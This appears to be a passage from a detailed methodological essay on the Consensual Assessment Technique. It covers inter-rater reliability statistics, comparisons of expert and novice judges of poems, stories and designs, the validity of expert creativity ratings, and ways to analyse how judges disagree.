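The customary minimum of .70 applies to the panel's average. Thresholds for the ICC are less settled. Koo and Li call values below .50 poor, .50 to .75 moderate, .75 to .90 good and anything higher excellent. A medical study of heel fractures, *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, instead used cut-offs by Cicchetti, under which .40 to .59 is fair, .60 to .74 good and .75 or more excellent. The example's single-judge agreement of .66 is therefore moderate on Koo and Li's scale and good on Cicchetti's. Koo and Li say that no standard value for acceptable reliability exists, and they apply their labels to the whole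 confidence interval. With five products, an alpha of .875, which is good on their scale, has an interval from about .37 to .99, or from poor to excellent.

Reliability also falls when the products are similar, which Jeffries suspected had happened in his pilot studies. If the products in the example had been alike enough to halve P, and the judges had made the same errors, single-judge reliability would have been .54 and alpha .78.

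### When judges are not interchangeable

The psychologists Nils Myszkowski and Martin Storme criticised the reliance on alpha in 2019, arguing that it treats judges as interchangeable. Alpha allows for one judge being stricter than another, but it assumes that a given difference in creativity changes every judge's rating by the same amount. Real judges differ in how much of the scale they use and how well they tell products apart.

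The example violates this assumption. Judge 1 uses scores from 1 to 5 and Judge 3 only 2 to 4, yet their ratings correlate .94. Judge 2 correlates only .69 with Judge 1 and .68 with Judge 3. A factor analysis, which estimates how strongly each judge's ratings reflect a view shared by all three, attributes 96% of the variance in Judge 1's ratings to that shared view, 93% of Judge 3's and only 50% of Judge 2's. Five products are far too few for a real factor analysis, but the calculation shows that judges can differ in how closely they reflect the shared view, which alpha does not show.

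McDonald's omega is a reliability statistic that uses those estimates to allow for differences among judges. In the example, omega is .93 and alpha is .875. When judges' errors are independent, alpha cannot exceed the true reliability of the total, so this flaw can make panels look slightly less reliable than they are. A larger drawback is that a single figure for the panel does not show that one judge is much less informative than the other two.

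Myszkowski and Storme propose replacing the usual analysis with what they call Judge Response Theory. It borrows from item response theory, which test developers use to work out how hard each exam question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. In their version the judges take the place of the questions. One common model of this type gives the probability that judge j will rate product i at score c or higher:

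probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−aⱼ × (θᵢ − bⱼc)))

In this formula, exp is the exponential function and θᵢ (theta) is the product's creativity, which the model estimates from all the ratings. The threshold bⱼc is the level of creativity at which judge j has a 50% chance of giving at least score c, so a strict judge has high thresholds. The discrimination aⱼ determines how sharply the judge's ratings respond to creativity. If a product is one unit above a judge's threshold for a 5, a judge with a discrimination of 2 will give it at least a 5 about 88% of the time, while a judge with a discrimination of 0.5 will do so about 62% of the time.

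The model's creativity scores correct for each judge's strictness and give more weight to judges who distinguish well between more and less creative products. The model also estimates the precision of each product's score separately. This matters because a panel might reliably separate dull poems from good ones but disagree about which of the good ones is best. Alpha gives one overall figure, so it would not show this difference. Related models allow for missing ratings, so each judge can rate fewer products.

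These models need much more data than alpha. On a seven-point scale, each judge has six thresholds and one discrimination parameter, so three judges require 21 estimates in addition to the product scores. A judge's low discrimination may come from carelessness or from a considered taste that the other judges do not share, and the ratings alone cannot show which. A model that gives that judge less weight also departs from Amabile's plan of counting every qualified judge equally.

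For an ordinary panel of ten judges and 40 poems, researchers can find most of the problems that the models would find by calculating alpha, the single-judge reliability, and each judge's correlation with the average of the others. The models are more useful when there are hundreds of products or when judges rate different subsets.

### Which answers divide judges

Dumas and colleagues looked at disagreement one answer at a time. They gave 387 American pupils aged 8 to 12 a test that asked for surprising ideas. It had nine prompts in each of three formats: a use for an object, an example of something (such as something loud), and the end of a sentence. They report 10,449 responses, which is one from every pupil for each of the 27 prompts, but they also mention 788 missing answers, so the raters may have scored fewer.

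Five trained research assistants rated the originality of every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written it. Alpha was .844, but Dumas and colleagues got an ICC of only .224 for exact agreement, and all five raters gave the same score to just 588 answers. They do not specify which form of ICC they used. If it describes a single rater, part of the gap is because alpha describes the average of five raters, and the consistency of a single rater is .52. The rest would come from some raters being stricter than others. The average ratings would then be good enough to correlate with other measures, but one rater's score would be a poor basis for admitting a child to a programme.

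For each answer, the researchers calculated the variance of the five ratings and tried to predict it from features of the prompt, the answer and the child. They measured originality with software that calculates how distant in meaning an answer is from its prompt. They could not use the human ratings for this, because an average rating near either end of the scale leaves little room for disagreement.

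Their model accounted for 72% of the differences in disagreement. It used a technique that discards weak predictors to guard against chance findings, but they did not test it on a fresh set of answers. On average, raters disagreed more about answers that were:

- less original, according to the software
- longer and more detailed
- about uses for an object
- from younger children
- from boys

Originality was the strongest predictor of agreement among the raters. When one child gave "screaming" as an example of something loud, which the software scored as unoriginal, the raters' scores ranged from 1 to 3. Dumas and colleagues suggest that people who work in a creativity laboratory are most alert to highly original ideas and so agree on them more readily.

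Other disagreements came from answers with two parts. One child, asked for a surprising use for a toothbrush, wrote that when it is alive it can brush your teeth. Its scores covered the entire scale, from 1 to 5. A rater who focused on the brushing would find nothing new, while one who focused on the living toothbrush might find the answer very original. A long answer contains more such parts, and raters have to decide which of them is the idea. Dumas and colleagues review earlier experiments that found a similar problem, in which raters agreed less when they gave one score to a whole list of ideas than when they rated each idea separately.

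Some features were linked to disagreement only in combination. Raters disagreed more about highly original answers if they came from girls or from pupils identified as gifted. They also disagreed more about answers from Latino pupils who were still learning English or received special education, and from Asian pupils who had taken longer than average. The raters knew none of these facts about the pupils, so something in the wording or content of the answers must have caused the disagreement. Dumas and colleagues suspect that children with a smaller English vocabulary expressed their ideas more ambiguously, but they did not test this.

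Even with an overall alpha of .844, some children's scores are therefore less dependable than others. A researcher can find the least dependable scores by calculating the variance of the judges' ratings for each product, and then send those products to more judges. Anyone using such ratings to train an automated scorer should make the same check, because the average ratings will be less certain for some groups of children than for others.

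## Whom to choose as judges

Published poets are hard to recruit, while a university can supply a hundred students for course credit. Students can stand in for experts only if they give much the same scores. A high alpha among the students isn't enough to show this, so the researcher also has to compare their average ratings with those of experts who rated the same products.

In her first test of the technique, Amabile had psychologists, art teachers and artists at Stanford rate 22 collages made by girls aged 7 to 11. Kaufman and colleagues report that the artists' ratings correlated .65 with the art teachers' and .44 with the psychologists'. That order makes sense if knowledge of art matters. But with only 22 collages, the 95% confidence intervals run from about .31 to .84 for the art teachers and from .02 to .73 for the psychologists, so the difference may be due to chance.

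Her other comparisons gave higher correlations. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, report a correlation of .69 between experts' ratings of children's artwork and those of a mixed group of schoolteachers, graduate students and undergraduates. Poets' ratings of poems correlated at .80 with those of five well-educated people who were not poets. The poems were cinquains, a five-line form common in American primary schools. Few working poets write them, so these poets may have had little special knowledge to apply.

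Amabile also asked 14 students who were not studying art to rate 20 collages. Reliability was high, at .93 for their average rating and about .49 for a single judge. But she did not have experts rate the same collages, so these figures show only that the students agreed with one another.

### Ten poets and 106 students

Kaufman and colleagues ran a much larger comparison in 2008, using the science fiction haiku described earlier, which 205 college students had written. Ten published poets and 106 students at a Californian university rated the poems. The researchers found the poets through a poetry workshop's website for former members. All the raters worked alone and received the same instructions. The researchers removed four student raters who had skipped too many poems and filled in the remaining missing ratings with statistical estimates.

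Alpha was .832 for the ten poets and .935 for the students, but the students' alpha was higher because their panel was larger. The reliability of a typical single judge was .33 among the poets and .12 among the students. Ten students would have an alpha of about .58, and it would take 37 students to match the ten poets.

The students were a poor substitute for the poets, even though 37 students are easy to recruit and their average ratings were reliable. Those averages correlated only .216 with the poets', so they barely predict how the poets rated a poem.

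Unreliable ratings make any correlation look weaker than it is. To correct for this, a researcher divides the correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities multiplied together:

.216 / √(.832 × .935) = .24

The estimated correlation between two panels large enough for individual quirks to average out is barely higher than the observed one, so noise explains very little of the disagreement. Even an unlimited number of students would reach a correlation of only about .22 with these ten poets. Adding students makes their average a more stable measure of what students like.

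Nonexperts' ratings still measure public opinion. Kaufman and colleagues compare them to popular film awards, which often go to different people from the Academy Awards. A studio that wants to predict ticket sales might well prefer the public's opinion, but someone who wants to know which poems are creative by the standards of poetry needs poets as judges.

Two figures in the paper are odd. It adjusts the poets' alpha to a panel of ten and gets a lower value, .804, but there were already ten poets, so the adjustment should have changed nothing. The formula would give about .804 for cutting a panel of 12 to ten. The student average mentioned earlier, 6.88 on a six-point scale, is impossible. What appear to be the same students also rated stories on a ten-point scale, so the researchers may have mixed up the two scales.

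If all the students in fact rated the poems on a ten-point scale, their alpha and the correlation would still be valid, because neither depends on the length of the scale. But the ratings would no longer support the finding that students were more generous than poets.

### The same comparison with short stories

The students' ratings of stories come from *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009). College students had ten minutes to write a story called either "2305" or "Execution". Ten published writers, most with advanced degrees in writing or English, and 106 students rated the 203 usable stories. In the table below, the last five rows of each column can be calculated from the published alphas and correlations, except for the uncorrected correlation, which is itself one of the published figures.

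| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, ten experts | .832 | .924 |
| Alpha, 106 students | .935 | .925 |
| Alpha, ten students | .58 | .53 |
| Reliability of one expert | .33 | .55 |
| Reliability of one student | .12 | .10 |
| Students needed to match ten experts | 37 | 105 |
| Correlation between experts' and students' averages | .22 | .71 |
| The same, corrected for unreliability | .24 | .77 |

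Individual students agreed with each other slightly less about the stories than about the poems, yet their average story ratings were much closer to the experts'. A researcher who checked only how well the students agreed with each other could not have told that their poem ratings were so far from the poets'.

Whether .71 is good enough depends on the purpose. Kaufman, Baer and Cole cite a customary minimum of about .90 for scores that affect individuals, such as admission to a writing programme, and accept lower figures for comparing groups. If a promised prize in an experiment lowered experts' ratings of the creativity of stories by half a standard deviation, it would lower students' ratings by about .36 of a standard deviation (.50 × .71), and a researcher using student judges would need about twice as many stories to detect the difference. For poems, where the correlation is .22, the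 researcher would need about 21 times as many.

Even that assumes the prize doesn't affect the other qualities that influence students' ratings. If the prize makes people write funnier poems, and students reward humour more than poets do, the students' creativity ratings will rise even though the poets' ratings would not. A larger sample would not correct this error and would make the mistaken result look more certain.

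Kaufman, Baer and Cole suggest that the students did better with stories because most people read some fiction and few read poetry. This is plausible, but the stories may also have been easier to tell apart, since the experts also agreed more about them.

### Judges with some expertise

Kaufman and his co-authors use the term "quasi-experts" for people with partial training, who fall between published writers and random students. To see how well quasi-experts judge, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013, *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*) gave the same stories to four more groups: advanced students who worked on creativity research, working English teachers, and two groups training to teach.

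| Judges | Number | Correlation with the ten writers |
|---|---|---|
| Students of creativity research | 12 | .91 |
| English teachers | 9 | .86 |
| Trainee elementary teachers | 10 | .80 |
| Trainee English teachers | 10 | .77 |
| College students | 106 | .72 |
| College students, average of 100 random groups | 10 | .56 |

The writers' alpha of about .92 is a useful benchmark because it is roughly the correlation you would expect between their ratings and those of another ten similar writers. The ratings by students of creativity research correlated with the writers' ratings almost that highly. Alphas in the four groups ranged from .86 to .92, so a typical judge in any of them had a reliability of at least .34, compared with .10 for an ordinary student. A dozen such people could reasonably replace professional writers for rating amateur stories.

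Ten ordinary students make a poor panel, and the quality varies widely from one group to another. Across the 100 random groups, the correlation with the writers' ratings ranged from .22 to .76. A researcher who recruits one such group can't tell where it falls in that range without asking experts.

More formal training did not always bring judges' ratings closer to the writers' ratings. The trainee English teachers did slightly worse than the trainee elementary teachers, who were not studying English. Interest in the work may matter more. Kaufman and Baer describe a study in which talented high-school writers rated 28 poems and 27 stories, and their ratings correlated with those of an expert panel at .78 for poems and .77 for stories. The college students rated different poems, so the contrast with .22 is only suggestive.

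That expert panel included both creative writers and creativity researchers. The two groups' ratings correlated at .87 for the poems but only .67 for the stories, so the teenagers agreed with the experts about as closely as different kinds of expert agreed with each other.

Film ratings also suggest that expertise is a matter of degree. Jonathan Plucker and colleagues found that professional critics' ratings correlated .72 with those of users of the film website IMDb and .43 with those of 129 college students. The IMDb users, many of them presumably keen filmgoers, gave ratings that correlated .65 with the students'. But participants rated how good the films were, and a film can be good without being especially creative.

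### Engineering and electronic textiles

Kaufman and colleagues expected partial expertise to be less useful in engineering, where practitioners share a more settled body of knowledge. They had 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rate pictures of mousetraps. The engineers' creativity ratings correlated .52 with the engineering students' and .29 with the psychology students'. The two student groups' ratings correlated .96.

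Kaufman and colleagues conclude that the engineering students were poor substitutes. But the study used only five mousetraps, so the confidence interval around .52 runs from about −.67 to .96, or from strong disagreement to near-perfect agreement. First-year students may also have too little training to count as quasi-experts. All three groups gave similar ratings for whether a mousetrap would work, so non-experts may judge some qualities of a design better than they judge others. That possibility is worth testing with more products.

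A new field may have very few experts. For *Consensual Assessment in the New Domain of E-Textiles*, Phonethibsavads, Dahn and colleagues (2020) had judges use photographs and short descriptions to rate 40 e-textile projects (clothing and accessories with electronic circuits sewn into them). The judges were three pioneers of the field, four schoolteachers with about 100 hours of training and teaching experience in it, and 19 trainee teachers with none.

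| Judges | Number | Reliability of the average | Reliability of one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers | 3 | .83 | .62 |
| Trained teachers | 4 | .77 | .45 |
| Trainee teachers | 19 | .92 | .37 |

These novices agreed with each other far more than the students who rated poems did, and about nine of them would match the reliability of the three pioneers. Phonethibsavads and colleagues therefore suggest that larger panels of novices could be used. They add that novices represent the general public's opinion, but they report no correlation between the groups' average ratings, so readers cannot tell how far that opinion differs from the pioneers'.

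The case for the trained teachers is stronger. Phonethibsavads and colleagues formed every possible panel of two pioneers and two teachers, and these 18 panels had an average reliability of .79. This implies that a pioneer's ratings correlated about .47 with a teacher's, roughly the same as the correlation between two teachers. If the two groups had held very different standards, mixing them would have lowered reliability much more.

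The pioneers also gave lower scores, averaging 2.58 out of 5, while the other two groups each averaged 3.27. The paper calls the difference between pioneers and novices statistically significant, but its table gives a p-value of .075, above the usual .05 cut-off.

### Which products need experts

Novices may overrate an idea because it is new to them. Phonethibsavads and colleagues describe an earlier study of improvised theatre in which novices gave high scores to scenes built on gimmicks, such as having audience members supply lines of dialogue. Experts, who had probably seen these tricks in their first classes, cared more about the performers' technique. People who have read little poetry can make the same mistake when judging poems.

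Experts and novices may disagree even more about abstract pictures. Mutter and Hübner (2024), in *The effect of expertise on the creation and evaluation of visual compositions*, asked people to arrange seven black discs on a white square into the most creative picture they could. Another 50 people, who reported their own experience in art and design, rated the 55 pictures. The creativity ratings of the 12 who described themselves as artists or designers correlated −.17 and −.15 with those of the two least experienced groups. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero, but with 55 pictures they rule out agreement close to that found for stories.

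The experts tended to favour more abstract arrangements, while the others preferred pictures of something recognisable. Experts also gave somewhat higher ratings to pictures by more experienced makers (a correlation of .24), while the least experienced raters gave them lower ones (−.35). Mutter and Hübner take this as evidence that only experts could directly identify creative people.

That goes too far, because the .24 is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, and experience is not the same as creativity. More importantly, the experts barely agreed with each other. The reliability of their average rating was .485, equivalent to about .07 for a single expert. Under Amabile's definition, a panel like this has not measured creativity, whatever its members' qualifications. The study is stronger evidence against using novices to judge abstract work than for relying on a dozen self-described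 artists.

A study of music gives another reason to look beyond qualifications. For *An Application of Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* (2001), Maud Hickey had several groups rate 11 compositions by children aged about 9 to 11. The three composers were the most accomplished judges, but they didn't agree with each other. Music teachers, theorists and two groups of children did agree within their groups, though the children's ratings were unrelated to the adults'. Phonethibsavads and colleagues attribute the difference between the composers and the teachers to experience with beginners' work, which teachers assess regularly, and say the composers judged by their own stylistic preferences.

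An older criticism of experts may have the same explanation. In 1994, Mark Runco and colleagues found that their experts did not clearly separate the best artworks from the worst, and argued that experts are insensitive to small differences in creativity. The result is weak because they used no more than three experts at a time, but a judge who finds all amateur work dull may fail to tell the better pieces from the worse ones.

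Experience making a kind of work can matter separately from familiarity with it. Among the online raters in *Expertise in evaluating choreographic creativity*, people who had choreographed contemporary dance gave different creativity ratings from people who had not, and so did those who called themselves experts in creativity. Having taken dance classes or watched contemporary dance live made no detectable difference. The analysis compared how high the ratings were, not how the raters ranked the dances.

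The results so far do not fit Kaufman and Baer's proposal that experts should be needed most in the sciences, where expertise involves a large body of shared knowledge, and least in the arts. Poetry shows one of the widest gaps between experts and students, even though it has no agreed body of knowledge comparable to that of engineering. Familiarity better explains the difference between poems and stories, and it also fits the results for film, improvised theatre and abstract pictures. This explanation is still a guess based on a few kinds of product, and nobody has tested it properly in science or engineering.

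### Calibrating non-experts

A researcher who has expert ratings from an earlier study can use them to prepare cheaper judges. Dollinger and Shafran (2005), in *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research*, did this with drawings that 200 students had made by completing the same set of printed fragments. Five artists rated the drawings in the usual way, and five psychologists rated them after seeing the 16 scored examples mentioned earlier. The two groups' average ratings correlated at .91, and both sets of scores had nearly the same correlations with other measures of creativity.

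Kaufman and Baer describe this as a small study of 20 drawings. They may have misread the abstract, which mentions 20 ratings, presumably because ten judges each scored two qualities. A more serious limitation is that no untrained group rated the drawings for comparison. The psychologists might have agreed with the artists without seeing any examples, so the benefit of the preparation is unknown.

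Calibration is most useful to a laboratory that repeats one task with similar participants, because it can reuse the same scored examples. Judges calibrated on haiku may not rate sonnets well.

### Choosing a panel

The safest rule is to use experts unless someone has already shown that a cheaper group's average ratings closely match theirs, for the same kind of product and makers of similar ability. On present evidence, that leads to these choices:

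| Product | Judges to use |
|---|---|
| Adults' poems | Poets, or editors and teachers who read a lot of poetry |
| Amateur short stories | English teachers or students of creativity research |
| Simple collages and drawings | Art teachers, or non-experts calibrated on the same task |
| Children's music | Music teachers |
| Abstract pictures and contemporary dance | Practitioners, after a pilot to check that they agree |
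| Engineering designs | Engineers, until there is better evidence |
| Photo captions and story titles | Well-read adults, since the task has no obvious experts |

Within a field, the best judges are those who often see work at the makers' level. Kaufman and Baer point out that a jury of Pulitzer Prize winners would not be ideal for judging poems by nine-year-olds. The makers' own teachers should not be judges, because they may recognise the work. *Music learning motivation and students' musical creative performance* uses three experts with at least five years' experience and no teaching relationship with the participants.

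Ordinary students are the right judges when the research is about what ordinary people find creative. They may also be adequate for comparing groups of short stories, if the researcher can recruit about a hundred. Kaufman and Baer advise treating validity claims as more tentative for captions and other tasks without recognised experts.

If no earlier study covers the type of product, the researcher can run the comparison on part of the collection. The cheaper judges rate everything, and a small expert panel rates a random sample. A sample of 50 products gives a usable but rough estimate. An observed correlation of .80 between the two groups' ratings would have a confidence interval from about .67 to .88, compared with .72 to .86 for 100 products.

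The experts' own reliability limits how highly another panel's ratings can correlate with theirs. If the experts' alpha is .80, even judges who perfectly captured their shared view would correlate only about .89 with them, the square root of .80. Researchers should therefore report both panels' alphas and the correlation before and after correcting for unreliability. They should also keep the two panels' ratings separate. If they averaged ten poets' ratings together with 106 students', students would supply more than 90% of the ratings.

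## What agreement among experts does and does not prove

A panel is reliable if a similar panel would give much the same scores. It is valid if the scores measure creativity, which reliability alone cannot show. In the haiku study by Kaufman and colleagues, the poets' and students' average scores were both reliable but barely correlated, so they cannot both be good measures of the same quality. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that experts who agree may still be using inappropriate standards, misunderstanding the instructions or following a biased agenda.

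Long and Wang reviewed studies of the technique and found that most examined reliability, or how consistent the judges were, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*. Long warns that people have used the technique for 40 years without much evaluation of its validity. This matters for automation because a system that reproduces a panel's scores also reproduces the panel's mistakes. If poets give extra credit for polished wording, an accurate model of their ratings will do the same.

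### Experts as final arbiters

Kaufman and colleagues base the technique's validity on the claim that experts are "the final arbiters of what is creative" in their field. Baer and McKool defend this claim by arguing that Nobel committees rely on people who know the subject rather than on a checklist, and that nobody has a better standard for checking those people's verdicts. The CAT applies the same procedure to everyday work, using a group of experts because they never agree completely. Baer and McKool grant that expert opinion changes over time, but they think this matters little for students' poems, since few of these are cutting-edge work.

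In ASCD's *We Can Trust Creativity Tests* (1994), a reply to an article by Baer, the educational psychologist Bonnie Cramond objected to this reliance on experts. She argued that innovators may have particular trouble winning recognition from people with a stake in the status quo. Van Gogh, for example, struggled to get his work shown at any gallery except his brother's.

Baer and McKool seem to accept that creativity can exist before experts recognise it, because they pity artists "whose genius is only recognized when it is too late". If it can, experts can miss it, and how often they do so is a question for research. If creativity were simply whatever the experts of the day recognise, a panel could never be wrong, but Van Gogh's paintings would have become creative after his death without changing at all.

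Experts can also agree for reasons that have little to do with creativity. Kaufman and colleagues recruited their ten poets from the alumni of one poetry workshop, so tastes they picked up there may explain some of the agreement. Judges may also follow the same fashion, or all reward technical skill.

### Creativity, skill and appeal

A valid measure of creativity should not turn out to be a measure of something else, such as neatness. Psychologists call this discriminant validity. For the Amabile collage study mentioned earlier, Baer and McKool report correlations for other qualities besides technical goodness and aesthetic appeal:

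| Quality | Correlation with creativity |
|---|---|
| Novel use of materials | .81 |
| Complexity | .76 |
| Aesthetic appeal | .43 |
| Technical goodness | .13 |
| Expression | −.05 |
| Neatness | −.26 |

A factor analysis grouped 23 such ratings into two clusters, creativity and technical goodness. A similar study of poems found three clusters: creativity, style and technical correctness.

These judges were clearly rewarding more than tidy work. But Baer and McKool treat the low correlations as proof that creativity is distinct and the high ones as proof that it is related to the right things. Unless researchers say in advance which correlations should be high, almost any pattern can count as support. The .81 correlation for novel materials is persuasive because most definitions of creativity include novelty, but the .76 for complexity might only mean that judges prefer collages with more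 in them.

The results for children's stories are less reassuring. *Creative Storytelling in Childhood Is Related to Exam Performance at Age 16* (Toivainen, Malanchini and colleagues, 2017) reports ratings of stories that 59 nine-year-olds in England and Wales wrote about three farm pictures. Three primary school teachers and three psychology undergraduates rated each story on ten qualities relative to the other 58, and alpha was highest for creativity.

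The judges' ratings formed two clusters, one containing creativity, imagination, novelty, detail, emotion, vocabulary and how much the judges liked the story, and the other containing logic, grammar and straightforwardness. The published loadings, which show how closely each rating follows each cluster, imply that creativity correlated about .96 with liking and about .95 with novelty. These judges' creativity scores are therefore almost interchangeable with their ratings of how much they liked the stories.

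People may enjoy stories because they are creative, so the .96 doesn't prove that the judges were rating the wrong thing. But the study can't rule out that they were rating enjoyment. The separation from logic and grammar is also weaker than it looks, because the statistical method forces the two clusters to be uncorrelated. When Toivainen and colleagues combined the ratings in each cluster into a score, the two scores correlated at .62.

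The overlap was nearly as large in the lettering study described earlier. Aesthetic appeal explained about 86% of the variation in creativity scores, and noise alone would account for about 8%.

Experiments are better evidence that experts respond to something more specific than general quality. *The Case for Domain Specificity of Creativity* (Baer, 1998) describes one in which 79 seventh-graders practised thinking skills related to poetry for several weeks. They and 78 matched pupils then wrote poems and stories. Experts rated the trained group's poems as much more creative than the matched pupils', but not their stories. If the experts had been rewarding general writing ability, the training should have raised the ratings of both, unless it improved a skill that only poems need.

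Baer also had 50 eighth-graders make four kinds of product, including poems and stories. The creativity scores for different products correlated only .06 on average. Scores for poems and stories correlated .23, and .19 when he repeated the comparison with 128 pupils. One poem is a noisy sample of a pupil's ability, but Baer reports that correlations like these stay low after correction for measurement error. If the panel had mainly rewarded intelligence or fluent writing, the correlations should have been higher.

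### Stability over time

The most direct test of stability would have a new panel rate the same products years later, but most of the available studies don't do this. Baer reports that the creativity of nine-year-olds' stories correlated .58 with that of stories the same children wrote a year later. He compares this with the .60 to .80 typical of IQ tests at that age. The correlation is impressive for a score based on one story, and it shows that the ratings capture something lasting about the children. This could be creativity or another lasting trait, such as a large vocabulary.

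The popularity of famous works can be compared over much longer periods. *Revered Today, Loved Tomorrow* (Vartanian, Vartanian and colleagues, 2016) describes two studies by the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton. In one, he measured the popularity of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets in three periods, using signs such as how often people quoted them. Popularity in the nineteenth century correlated .83 with popularity in the early twentieth century and .76 with popularity since the 1950s. In the other, he studied 496 operas by 55 composers. Operas that did well at first also tended to do well in modern times, but the strength of this link varied with changes in fashion.

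These results make it unlikely that taste is merely a passing fashion. However, later readers' judgments of Shakespeare aren't independent of earlier ones, because readers meet the sonnets that earlier editors chose for anthologies, which helps keep the same ones popular. Haiku from a psychology experiment aren't anthologised, so the lasting popularity of famous works is little evidence of how a panel would rate those haiku in 20 years.

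### Predicting later achievement

If expert ratings identify creative people, those people should go on to achieve more creatively. Cramond pointed out in 1994 that supporters of consensual assessment had not yet tried to show this over the long term. Since then, Toivainen and colleagues have compared stories children wrote at nine with their national exam results at 16. The stories' rated creativity correlated .41 with English grades and .32 with maths. With 59 children, the 95% confidence interval for English runs from about .17 to .60.

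Some of this could reflect general ability, so Toivainen and colleagues also took account of intelligence and school performance at nine, and of two personality traits at 16. The story ratings still explained a further 7% of the variation in English grades, but added nothing reliable for maths. However, exam grades are not creative achievements, and the score that predicted English combined all seven ratings in the creativity cluster, including vocabulary and detail, which would help a child in an English exam even without creativity. The children also wrote their stories at home under their parents' supervision, so some parents may have helped.

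The longest follow-up concerns the 40 architects in MacKinnon's Berkeley study. Between 1957 and 1961, five local experts and six editors of architecture journals rated each architect's creativity, and the architects ranked one another. In 2006, the American Institute of Architects asked its members to name their favourite buildings, which produced a list of 248. Members of the public then rated photographs of those buildings, and the 150 they liked best formed a second list. Vartanian and colleagues checked which of the 40 architects had a building on either list.

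Seven had one on the members' list, and five of those seven also had one on the public's. Decades earlier, all three groups of judges had given the listed architects higher scores:

| Judges in 1957–61 | Gap on members' list | Gap on public's list |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts | 1.73 | 1.26 |
| Journal editors | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| The architects themselves | 1.78 | 1.19 |

The gaps are measured in standard deviations, and by convention a gap above 0.8 is large. They are more striking because all 40 architects were already eminent, which leaves less variation to predict from. But the estimates depend on very few people. In one analysis, each extra point from the experts on a seven-point scale multiplied an architect's odds of being on the members' list by 1,339, which is too extreme to take literally.

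The judges were also rating architects, whose average age was 49, rather than sets of anonymous buildings. Famous architects attract prominent commissions, and prominent buildings become favourites, so the ratings may have measured existing fame, which then helped the architects stay famous. The study supports trusting experts to identify who will matter in their field, but it isn't a test of the CAT.

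Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi's well-known follow-up doesn't fill the gap either. They traced 27 of their art students five years after graduation, but The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* presents this as a test of the students' working style, not of the critics' ratings. Researchers have followed people who took the Torrance Tests, which Baer rejects as invalid, for longer. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* reports that children's scores from a study begun in 1958 correlated moderately with personal creative achievements 50 years later, but not with publicly recognised ones.

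### The case against averaging

All this evidence concerns average ratings. *Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?* argues that averaging discards useful information. New ideas often divide people, so a method that seeks consensus may favour safe ones. If three judges give a strange poem 5, 5 and 1, it averages 3.7 and ranks below a poem that all three gave a 4.

The paper's example is decorated Easter eggs. Artists and craftspeople admired their beauty and the risk of working on something so fragile. Priests and ethnographers cared more about tradition and generally disliked departures from it. A panel of only artists would probably agree more, but a researcher would learn nothing from it about how priests and ethnographers judge the eggs.

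The researchers propose a second analysis after an ordinary panel has finished, which they call the Divergent, Open-Ended and Generative (DOG) approach. It needs at least three judges, and preferably five to seven. For every product, the researcher calculates the mean of the judges' ratings and their standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. These two numbers define five groups:

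| Group | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguously creative | Top 10% | Below 0.25 |
| Ambiguously creative | Top 10% | Above 1.0 |
| Unambiguously uncreative | Bottom 10% | Below 0.25 |
| Ambiguously uncreative | Bottom 10% | Above 1.0 |
| Ambiguous potential | Usually near the middle | The largest in the set |

With three judges giving whole-number scores, the standard deviation is below 0.25 only if all three give the same score. The cut-offs are only suggestions, and a researcher can instead take the ten clearest cases for each group. The researcher then studies the products in each group and can interview the makers and judges about them.

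To try this out, the researchers returned to imaginary creatures that 872 American eighth-graders had drawn and described. Two teams of three teaching artists had each rated about half of them, with intraclass correlations of .87 to .92. Despite this reliability, the judges disagreed sharply about some creatures. One pupil's creature was a book called Smile, which received ratings of 4, 4 and 1. Another pupil drew nothing and explained that the creature was an invisible ghost. The creatures that all the judges rated highly tended to be complete and detailed, while many of the disputed ones were funny, abstract or unfinished.

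The researchers suspect that the judges, who were all white, favoured pupils like themselves, because seven of the ten pupils in the most disputed group were not white. The other groups don't fit this explanation. The unanimously praised group was 70% white, close to the 66% in the whole sample, and the unambiguously uncreative group was entirely white. Baer and McKool describe an earlier study that found no significant difference between experts' creativity ratings of Black and white eighth-graders' writing, though it found small differences in poetry involving Latino pupils. Equal average ratings don't rule out bias, but groups of ten pupils are too small to establish it.

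The reasons given for the disagreements are also guesses, since the researchers worked from the drawings and descriptions without interviewing the judges. In many cases, one judge gave a much lower score than the other two.

Baer and McKool's defence of group judgment predates this proposal but suggests a reply to it. Averaging reduces the effect of individual judges' mistakes, and it still counts dissent, because one enthusiast raises the score of a poem the others dislike. Disagreement among three judges, however, is a very noisy measurement. If all 872 creatures were equally divisive, with a true standard deviation of 0.8 in their scores, chance alone would give the ten most disputed standard deviations of about 1.7 or more. The most disputed group in the study averaged 1.69. The true standard deviation is unknown, so this calculation shows only that the disputes could have arisen by chance.

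A larger panel can show whether judges disagree because of the products themselves. The researcher splits ten judges into two groups of five, calculates the standard deviation of each product's ratings within each group, and correlates the two sets of standard deviations. A high correlation means that the same products divide both groups, so the disagreement is a property of the products and worth studying. If the correlation is near zero, only the mean ratings are dependable.

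### Two poems with the same mean

In this invented example, six poets rate two poems from 1 to 7:

| Poem | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 2.19 |

Poem A is probably competent and ordinary, though the judges may have chosen the middle of the scale because they didn't know what to make of it. No judge thinks Poem B is ordinary, so its mean of 4 doesn't reflect any judge's opinion. That mean is also much less certain than Poem A's. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.7 to 6.3, so another six poets might rate B well above or well below A.

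The ratings of the other poems help explain the split. If the same three poets are always on one side, the panel contains two groups with different tastes, and the researcher should report a separate average for each. If the judges split only on B, something about that poem caused it, such as doubt over whether it follows the assignment. The researcher can ask the judges about the cause once all the scores are in.

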